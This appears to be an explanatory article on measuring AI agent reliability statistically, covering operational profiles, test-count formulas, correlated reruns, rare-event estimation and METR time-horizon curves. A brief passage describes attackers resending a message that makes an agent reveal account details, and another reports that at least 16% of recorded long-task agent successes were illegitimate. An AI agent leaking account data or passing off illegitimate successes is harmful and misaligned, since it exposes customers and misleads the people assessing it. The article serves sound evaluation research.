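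To test how memory might affect their results, the researchers asked a model 299 BoolQ questions in one continuous session and recorded how much text accumulated. They then modeled the effect of memory by raising the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% or 94.5%, and found that the overall estimate shifted smoothly. This test covers a change in the average success rate but not a run of failures with a common cause, which is the greater worry with agents.

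### Different wordings of the same request

Categories also hide differences in how people phrase things. A conventional program can treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" as identical, but a language model may handle one wording of a request correctly and another wrongly. Zhao therefore adds a second layer to the profile. For each demand d, let K(w | d) be the probability that a user expresses it in wording w. The failure probability for the demand is then an average over wordings:

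θ(d) = Σ K(w | d) · θ(d, w)

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of refund requests written in complete sentences and 10% of those written in fragments. If 30% of requests are written in fragments, the true failure rate for refund requests is 3.7%. Testers who wrote one prompt in complete sentences for each demand would report 1%. Rerunning each prompt a hundred times would not correct this estimate, because reruns measure only the randomness in the agent's responses to one wording.

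Zhao cites a 2024 experiment by Sclar and colleagues, who changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning and saw the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differ by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest gap they found, and the model was a small one from 2023, so the figure is no guide to current agents. The experiment also didn't measure how often the bad formats would occur in real use, which K is meant to represent.

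The easiest way to get K right is to test with real messages, since these already contain the wordings that customers use, in the right proportions. Adding a further allowance for wording would then count it twice. Without real messages, the assessor might ask a language model to produce paraphrases. Zhao warns that paraphrases can change a request's meaning, and that a measure of textual similarity will not reliably detect this. Even faithful paraphrases may be ones that no customer would write. When K is unknown, Zhao suggests taking the worst result over a set of plausible distributions.

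### Estimating the profile from logs

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues outline how an operator could estimate the category shares from real use by collecting logs, assigning each task to a category with rules or an automated classifier, counting the tasks in each category, and repeating this as new logs arrive. Classifier errors can distort the estimated share of a rare category, just as an oracle's false alarms can distort the estimated rate of a rare failure. If 1% of conversations are disputes, and the classifier catches them all but also labels 1% of the other conversations as disputes, it will count about twice as many disputes as there were.

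Small logs need a further allowance. One tool for this is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley introduced in 1996 and which, like HIP-LLM, replaces a single prior with a set of them. If n_j of N logged demands belong to category j, the probability that the next demand belongs to it lies between

n_j / (N + s) and (n_j + s) / (N + s)

where s is a constant, usually 1 or 2, that sets how cautious the model is. In effect, the model adds s imaginary demands to the log and lets them fall in any category.

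For the billing agent, with s = 2 and the failure rates in the table, the failure probability for the next demand lies between 3.20% and 3.25% if the log has 1,000 conversations in the proportions 70, 25 and 5. With 20 conversations in the same proportions, it lies between 3.0% and 5.6%. If the two imaginary demands might also belong to an unknown category in which the agent always fails, the upper limits rise to 3.4% and 12% respectively. These ranges reflect uncertainty about the prior and don't include sampling error. If one of 20 conversations is a dispute, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of disputes runs from 0.1% to 25%.

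A new product has no logs, so its operator can start from the tickets that human staff used to handle, although customers may ask software for things they would not ask a person, and vice versa. The operator can also use published studies of AI use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to an OpenAI report on how groups of people use ChatGPT, which they call the most comprehensive data available, and to Clio, a system for gathering statistics on AI use while protecting privacy. A designer can find categories in such studies that they might otherwise overlook, but the averages cover a very broad public and are a weak guide to one company's customers.

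### When the profile changes

Users learn what an agent can do and change what they ask of it. Suppose the billing agent's customers discover that it can settle disputes, and disputes grow from 5% to 15% of conversations. The overall failure rate rises from 3.2% to 6.0%, although the agent hasn't changed. If the developers also halve the failure rate on disputes, from 30% to 15%, the overall rate is 3.8%, which is still higher than the original 3.2% even though the agent has improved.

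The same effect complicates any comparison over time. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Better agents are the obvious explanation for increases this large, but the figures would also change if researchers delegated a different mix of tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of other tasks. A team that raised the share of monitoring in its delegated work from 30% to 60% would then raise its overall success rate from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. To isolate the improvement, an assessor would compare success rates for each type of task and give each type the same weight in both months.

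If only the mix of categories has changed, the operator can reweight the old test results without running new tests. But the operator can't detect a change within a category by counting the demands in each one. For example, customers may move from simple disputes to complicated ones while disputes still make up 5% of the log. To notice such a change, the operator has to keep testing a sample of recent demands.

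Attackers change the profile more abruptly. An ordinary customer who triggers a failure will probably try something else, while an attacker who finds a message that makes the agent reveal account details will send it repeatedly. A demand absent from the logs can therefore become common within a week. Zhao concludes that attackers, who adapt to defences, need not follow any profile estimated from past use. A low p from ordinary traffic is therefore no evidence that an agent can withstand attack, and Zhao would support security claims separately from the reliability estimate, with adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

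### Whether agents are too open-ended for a profile

Rabanser and colleagues object that an agent has no fixed distribution of demands. This objection is strongest for general assistants. Any list of categories short enough to use would group together tasks with very different failure rates. Even a single category, such as booking flights, would include both easy and hard requests, because a booking is harder when the airline has just changed its website's layout.

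A narrow product avoids much of this because its designers can limit which requests the agent handles. A billing agent can pass every request outside its scope to a human. The operator can then treat these requests as one category, in which a handover is the correct outcome, and measure how often the agent hands them over. Limited permissions also help. Zhao's example service cannot change accounts, so no request can make it issue a refund.

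Between these extremes, the assessor can estimate a range for the profile and calculate the resulting range for the failure rate. If disputes make up between 2% and 15% of the billing agent's work, and the other two categories keep their proportions, its failure rate is between 2.4% and 6.0%. That is precise enough for an operator who needs a rate below 10%, but an operator who needs a rate below 5% has reason to get better usage data. An assessor who knew nothing about the mix could still say that p lies between 1% and 30%, the failure rates of the best and worst categories.

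Intervals do not solve this problem for a general assistant, though. They help only with categories that somebody has tested, and each untested category widens the interval for p by its full share of use. If the tests cover half of what people ask the assistant, the interval is at least 50 percentage points wide.

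## How many test runs a failure rate claim needs

Once tests follow the operational profile, an assessor can calculate how many a claim about p needs. The calculation is simplest when no test fails. If the tests are independent, an agent passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent with p = 2.5%, the limit in Zhao's billing example, would pass 50 tests in a row 28% of the time, so 50 straight passes are weak evidence that p is lower. It would pass 119 in a row less than 5% of the time.

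To find the number of tests for any claim, choose a confidence level C, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C, and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives 119 failure-free tests to show that the failure rate p is below 2.5%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. For small p, the number of tests n is close to 3/p. Raising the confidence to 99% increases n by about half.

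The confidence level describes the test procedure. An agent whose p is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. But many agents that meet the limit will also fail. An agent with a p of 2% meets a 2.5% limit but has only a 9% chance of passing all 119 tests. It would need a p of about 0.6% to have an even chance.

### When some tests fail

An assessor can allow for failures by running more tests. If the plan permits k failures, n must be large enough that an agent at the limit would have k or fewer failures at most 5% of the time:

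Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) ≤ 1 − C

The table gives the resulting number of tests at 95% confidence, with the larger figures rounded.

| Failures observed | p below 2.5% | p below 0.1% | p below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 2,995 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 188 | 4,740 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 6,290 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 418 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |

The assessor has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose a team plans 119 tests, sees one failure, and extends the series to 188. An agent with a p of exactly 2.5% then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. Trying several configurations causes a bigger error. If a team tests ten configurations that all have a p of 2.5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 119 tests without a failure. If the team repairs the agent after a failure, the count restarts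 at zero because the earlier tests were run on a different configuration.

### The limits of testing

Engineers knew long before language models that testing can take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10^10 hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

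Butler and Finelli found one exception. Let K be the number of demands per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted failure probability, and R the time it takes to test one demand. The expected test time is then about

R · K · t / P

A system that receives one demand a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each demand would need only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli doubted this would help much in practice, because systems with infrequent demands usually take longer to handle each one, and somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right.

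Agents partly fit the exception, since a developer can run many copies at once. At ten minutes a task, 300,000 tasks would take one copy nearly six years, but 1,000 copies would finish in about 50 hours. Judging the results is harder. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 10.8 minutes per run, and at that rate reviewing all 300,000 would take 54,000 hours. An automated judge would be much faster, but its false alarms would probably outnumber the real failures.

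*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a fatality rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour.

Estimating the failure rate itself takes more tests than setting an upper bound on it, because the typical error relative to the rate depends on how many failures the testers see. For a margin of 20% at 95% confidence, they need (1.96 / 0.2)^2, or about 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would need about 9,600 tests, and one with a rate of 0.1% would need 96,000.

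Less serious events are more common and therefore easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about injuries or crashes. Similarly, a few hundred conversations will show how often a support agent gives an awkward answer, but they provide very little information about how often it discloses somebody else's account details.

A clean record is also a weaker basis for prediction than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is

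t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds of 10^9 failure-free hours must first observe 10^9 failure-free hours. By similar reasoning, 3,000 support conversations without a failure give roughly even odds that the next 3,000 will also have none.

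An observer with good reasons to trust the program could predict more, so Littlewood and Strigini examined what those reasons might be. One is the developer's record. If all n products of a development method have succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 86%, far too low to support a claim of ultra-high reliability. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. An agent developer who cites an earlier model's record faces the same difficulty. Mathematical proofs also help, but they can contain errors, and the formal description of the program may not match the world it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would raise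 confidence somewhat but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

### Why repeated runs are not independent tests

The formulas above assume independent tests. Agent developers often have only a few hundred tasks, so they run each one several times. Runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, because some tasks are harder than others.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how strong this tendency is in data from METR, a research organisation that times software professionals on tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. The data cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run succeeded or every run failed. That share would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the AI and on how long the task takes a person.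 Something about the individual tasks other than their length must have made repeated runs more likely to have the same result.

The effective sample size expresses the cost of this agreement. Let r be the correlation between two runs of the same task, and let σ² be the variance of a single run's outcome. The total number of successes in m runs of one task has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², where the additional term comes from the correlated pairs. That is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance for m independent runs. If a test series has n runs in all, with m per task, it therefore carries as much information about the failure rate as

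n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tests. For example, 200 tasks run ten times each give 2,000 results. If r is 0.6, they are worth 2,000 / 6.4, or about 312 independent tests. Even an unlimited number of reruns would be worth only 200 / 0.6, or 333. The table shows how the value of 2,000 runs depends on how a team spreads them.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent independent tests (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
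| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 400 | 5 | 588 |
| 200 | 10 | 312 |
| 20 | 100 | 33 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some agents. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, one agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved ten. Variation within tasks accounted for about 34% of the variance, so r was about 0.66. The 1,024 runs therefore gave about as much information as 180 independent tests.

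In the same data, the agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in another, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. This agreement means the score is repeatable on those 128 tasks, but it can make the score look more certain than it is for new tasks of the same kind. For new tasks, a correlation of 0.66 implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. An operator whose customers bring new tasks should use the 2.9-point standard error.

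Assessors should estimate r from their own tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correlation as a measure of an agent's reliability but explains that it also depends on the tasks. Adding some very easy and very hard tasks to a benchmark raises r even if the agent's behaviour on the others stays the same.

Results on different tasks can be correlated too. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian include a shared difficulty for each family in one of their statistical models. Similarly, if an operator generates 50 refund requests from a single template, a misunderstanding of the template could cause all 50 to fail. Runs on the same day may also share a server problem. The formula with r covers only repeated runs of the same task, so an assessor has to handle these other correlations separately, for example by spreading the tests over several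 days.

### What pass^k measures

Estimating a different quantity, pass^k, requires repeated runs of the same task. It is the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit its use for agents to Yao and colleagues (2024). If an agent succeeds on a task with probability s, all k runs succeed with probability s^k, and pass^k is the average of s^k over all tasks.

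Two agents that each succeed on 80% of runs can differ in pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four runs of a task. If the first agent has an 80% chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8^4, or 41%. If the second always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is 80%. Customers can fix most of the first agent's failures by asking again. This doesn't help with the second agent, but customers can learn which tasks to avoid.

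Raising a task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) gives the usual unbiased estimator, which is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. For a task with seven successes in ten runs, this estimates pass^4 as 35/210, or 17%, whereas 0.7^4 is 24%.

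The effect on real agents is large. METR summarises an AI by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which Merlet Echavarría (2026) required four successes out of four. The horizons became about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. (Researchers also use these data to study whether an agent's chance of failing changes during a long task, which is a separate question.)

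A buyer shouldn't read pass^k as the chance that an agent will succeed on k different tasks. The predictable agent in the example has a pass^4 of 80%, but it will succeed on all four of four different tasks only 41% of the time. The 41% depends only on the average success rate, so it is the same for both agents.

### More tasks or more runs

For estimating p, new tasks are always worth more than reruns, but they also cost more to write and check. If a new task costs A and a run costs B, the number of runs per task that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget is

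m = √[(A / B) · (1 − r) / r]

If r is 0.6 and a task costs 50 times as much as a run, m is about six. If a task costs no more than a run, because the operator can draw tasks from its logs and judge them automatically, the operator should run each task once.

Reruns are most misleading when no run fails. Suppose a team needs 119 clean tests to claim a p below 2.5%. It runs 12 tasks ten times each, and all 120 runs succeed. If the agent's failures depend entirely on the task, so that r is 1, the team has in effect run only 12 tests, and the 95% upper limit on p is 22%. If r is 0, all 120 runs count as separate tests, which is enough to support the claim. The team can't tell from these results which case applies, because estimating r requires some failures. Without other evidence about r, the team should count each task as one test.

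### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures matter even at rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, so even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times. Simply counting failures in test runs doesn't work at such low rates. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a failure has probability p, a sample much smaller than 1/p almost always contains no failures, whether p is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

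Wu and Hilton named the problem low-probability estimation and studied a simple version of it. Their inputs came from a known distribution, the model always chose its most likely next token, and the target behaviour was a single token. They looked for inputs that made the token more likely, and tried to infer its probability from the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a more adaptive search of the activations. However, a wrong refund seldom consists of a single token, and nobody knows the exact distribution of customers' messages.

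**Importance sampling**, the method that corrected the billing agent's dispute-heavy test mix, can also handle longer outputs. The assessor needs a fixed prompt, an oracle that recognises the failure, the token probabilities of the model under test, and a second model, the proposal, that fails more often. The proposal generates the outputs. Each failing output y then gets the weight

P(y) / G(y)

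where P(y) is its probability under the original model and G(y) its probability under the proposal. As before, the sum of the weights divided by the sample size gives the estimate, here of the original model's chance of failing on that prompt.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 outputs and the proposal fails half the time. If every failing output has the same weight, 1,000 outputs from the proposal give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million outputs for the same precision. With real proposals, the weights vary much more, so the reduction is smaller. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that, for most prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 importance samples agreed with those from 10,000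 ordinary samples, a tenfold reduction. The comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures at those rates.

The main danger is that the proposal misses a way of failing. If an agent can send a wrong refund in two equally likely ways, and the proposal in practice produces only one of them, the estimate will be about half the true value, with no sign of the error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore looks for a proposal that makes every route to the failure more likely by a similar factor. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another option, combining several proposals in a mixture.

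Agents add a difficulty because their runs are long, and the weight is a product over all the tokens the model produces. If the proposal gives each token a probability 1% lower than the original model does, the weight after 2,000 tokens is more than 400 million. When weights vary this much, a few runs can determine the whole estimate. Randomness in the tools doesn't affect the weight, because the tools respond the same way to both models and their probabilities cancel. A customer who uses a model through a commercial interface may also lack access to its token probabilities.

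*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of a proposal. It starts many outputs, pauses them at intervals, and uses the model's internal representations to estimate which ones seem most likely to end in the failure. It then shifts more of the sampling towards those. This helps because a very rare event can be a series of less rare ones. If one output in 100 takes a first wrong turn, one in 100 of those takes a second, and one in ten of those that take both ends in failure, the overall probability is 1 in 100,000, but no single stage is hard to observe.

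Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. It improves efficiency little if failing outputs look normal until the last moment. Using it on an agent would require copying the state of the agent's tools and files at every pause, which is possible in a simulated environment but usually impossible on live systems.

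These sampling methods estimate θ(x), the chance of failure on one demand, but an operator wants to know p, the average over all demands. An assessor could estimate θ(x) for each of 1,000 demands drawn from the logs and take the mean. But the sample would probably miss a type of request that makes up one demand in 5,000. If the agent always fails on that type, p is at least 0.02%. The sampling methods can reduce the number of runs per demand, but the assessor still needs to test just as many demands.

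### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives a method for accounting for queries that are missing from the sample. The method takes queries drawn from the same distribution as future use and measures the probability that each one elicits the unwanted behaviour, either from token probabilities or by sampling many answers. It then forecasts the highest such probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

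The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Its steps are:

1. Convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
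4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each elicit the behaviour at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst query elicits it 1% of the time. A line through these two points predicts that the worst of 10,000 queries would elicit it about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. An evaluation that sampled one answer per query would probably not have detected the behaviour.

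Jones and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which is the quantity closest to a reliability figure. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That may be enough to warn a developer of a problem, but it is much too imprecise to support a claim that a rate is below a specific limit.

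The forecast rests on ten queries, so a different sample could give a different line. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the scores follow a line. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that attackers will violate. Their longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, and they could not check longer ones because of the cost.

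The method also needs queries on which the behaviour is possible but unlikely. If an agent either always fails on a task or never does, every probability is 0 or 1, and there is no trend to extend. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that many agent tasks are close to this, although a few runs per task can't distinguish a 1% chance of failure from zero. Measuring a chance that small takes at least 100 runs per task, so a test with 1,000 tasks would need 100,000 runs, a third of the number needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 directly.

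### Conservative Bayesian inference

According to Littlewood and Strigini's argument, the only way to reduce the amount of testing is to start with justified beliefs about the agent. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that p is at most 0.01%. Like HIP-LLM, the method uses a set of priors. The set contains every prior that fits the stated beliefs, and the method reports the result for the least favourable one (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

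For tests without a failure, the worst case is easy to find. Let the assessor have confidence c that p is at most ε, and suppose the aim is to show that p is at most b, a looser limit. The least favourable prior puts the probability c exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean tests, the odds that p is at most b are then at least

[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]^n

With c at 80%, ε at 0.01% and b at 0.1%, the starting odds are 4 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 1,731 clean tests, compared with 2,995 under the formula that uses no prior belief. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 830 tests. With 50%, the number rises to 3,270, which is more than the formula requires.

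Good prior evidence therefore reduces the number of tests needed, but the method does not supply that evidence. To show that p is below 1 in 100,000, an assessor who was already 80% confident that p was below one in a million would still need about 173,000 tests without a failure. Such confidence is hard to justify for an agent. With a small conventional program, an assessor might argue from its simple design or a mathematical proof that it has no faults, but nobody can yet inspect a language model in that way.

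This simple version also stops working if even one test run fails. The prior belief that p is at most 0.01% allows p to be exactly zero. The least favourable prior then puts all of the assessor's confidence at zero, which a failure rules out. The assessor would have to add and defend another belief, for example that p is at least one in ten million.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the probability that the next series of demands will all succeed, which users are more likely to ask about. The paper derives the lowest value of that probability across a collection of priors. Its model still treats each demand as an independent trial.

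Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the independence assumption. They accept that it can be reasonable when demands are rare and the system returns to the same state between them, as in a reactor's protection system. But they show that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between tests can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, and they derive conservative limits on p that allow for correlation.

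More tests are needed when their results are positively correlated. Suppose successes and failures come in streaks, and the correlation between one test and the next is v. After a success, the chance of failure on the next test is only p(1 − v), so an agent with a p of 2.5% can pass a long series of tests because no bad streak has started. With v at 0.5, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence rises from 119 to 238, and with v at 0.9 it rises to 1,188.

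Agents that keep notes between tasks could easily fail in streaks, and testers can't tell from a record with no failures how long those streaks would last. Testers can remove this source of correlation by resetting the agent's memory before every test, but the result then applies only if the operator also resets the memory before every task in use.

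## Whether the chance of failure is constant during a long task

An operator who has tested an agent on one-hour tasks may want to know how it will do on ten-hour tasks. If the agent succeeds on 95% of the short tasks, and a long task is equivalent to ten short ones in a row, it should succeed on 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the long ones. This calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour as in the first. The chance of failure might instead rise as the agent's mistakes accumulate, or fall once it is past a difficult start.

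Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, describes these possibilities with two quantities. The survival curve S(t) is the probability of reaching time t without failing. The hazard is the rate of failure at time t among the runs that have lasted until then. If the hazard is a constant λ, S(t) is e^(−λt) and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. Engineers who predict reliability from a mean time between failures usually assume a constant hazard. The mean time to failure is easy to misread because only 37% of runs last that long. The half-life, by which time half the runs have failed, is (ln 2)/λ, or about 69% of the mean.

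A constant hazard would greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Tests of any length would estimate the same λ, so an assessor could run short tasks and calculate the chance of failure on long ones.

### Time horizons

Most of the evidence about agents comes from the 50% horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task lengths that agents complete half the time. Lengths are in human working time, whatever the agent's own speed. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. This produces a log-logistic curve:

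S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here T is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

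The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's suite at the time had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The times that humans need for the tasks are uncertain too. A systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

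Grading errors also affect long tasks most. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers found that at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A recorded success rate of 50% would then mean a true rate of 42% or less.

### Ord's half-life

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that a constant hazard could explain METR's data. An exponential curve fit the results about as well as METR's log-logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

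The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

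He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People appeared to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%.

### The Weibull refit

The Weibull curve allows the hazard to change with time. In terms of the 50% horizon T, it is

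S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant when the shape k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. If k is 0.7, for example, the hazard drops by 19% each time the elapsed time doubles.

Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data in January 2026. According to Ruiqi Zhao, Hamilton's shape parameter, k, was 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Hamilton also found that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, so it is unclear which of the two to use.

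The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference far from it. The table gives four curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | Success on 5-hour tasks | Success on 20-hour tasks | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 65% | 32% | 1.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.97 | 66% | 34% | 5.3 minutes |
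| Log-logistic, β = 0.7 | 62% | 38% | 0.85 minutes |

The Weibull curve with k = 0.7 and the log-logistic curve with β = 0.97 are equally steep at ten hours. Their predicted success rates differ by less than two percentage points on 5-hour and 20-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost four. A log-logistic curve with β = 0.7 is flatter in the middle, so its 99% horizon is the shortest of the three. Ord reports that the 99% horizons of Hamilton's fitted curves differ by a factor of 20, with the Weibull giving the shorter one, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

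This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, a constant hazard implies that the 99% horizon will reach ten hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. The delay grows to about 31 months under the Weibull curve with k = 0.7.

Even the smooth shape of these curves is doubtful for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's regression with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AIs. Every curve in the table assumes that success rates keep rising as tasks get shorter, but an extrapolation from ten hours to five minutes covers much of the range where they hardly rise.

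An assessor who needs 99% success on five-minute tasks should therefore test the agent on five-minute tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 independent tests without a failure, which is feasible for tasks this short. On tasks of 5.3 minutes, the equally steep Weibull and log-logistic curves give failure rates of 2.5% and 1%. Reliably deciding which curve is right would take about 400 independent tests at that length, far more than METR's 228 tasks of all lengths could supply.

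### Falling hazard or unequal tasks

In 2025, Ord had already raised another possible explanation for a falling curve of success against length. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and averaging over them can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.3 per hour. The agent succeeds on 87% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 24% success on ten-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 48%. Nearly all the ten-hour successes are on easy tasks, so the average hazard among surviving runs falls from 0.155 per hour at the start to 0.025 after ten hours, even though the hazard of each task stays constant.

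Demographers encountered this problem decades ago in mortality data, where the frailest people die first and the survivors seem to grow more robust. They call the hidden differences between people frailty. This objection applies especially to the human shape of 0.37, because the human curve combines people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, whereas each AI has its own curve.

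Ruiqi Zhao shows how little a horizon curve reveals about the hazard within a task. In the paper's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and a single run succeeds with probability

e^(−Z · (t/s)^k)

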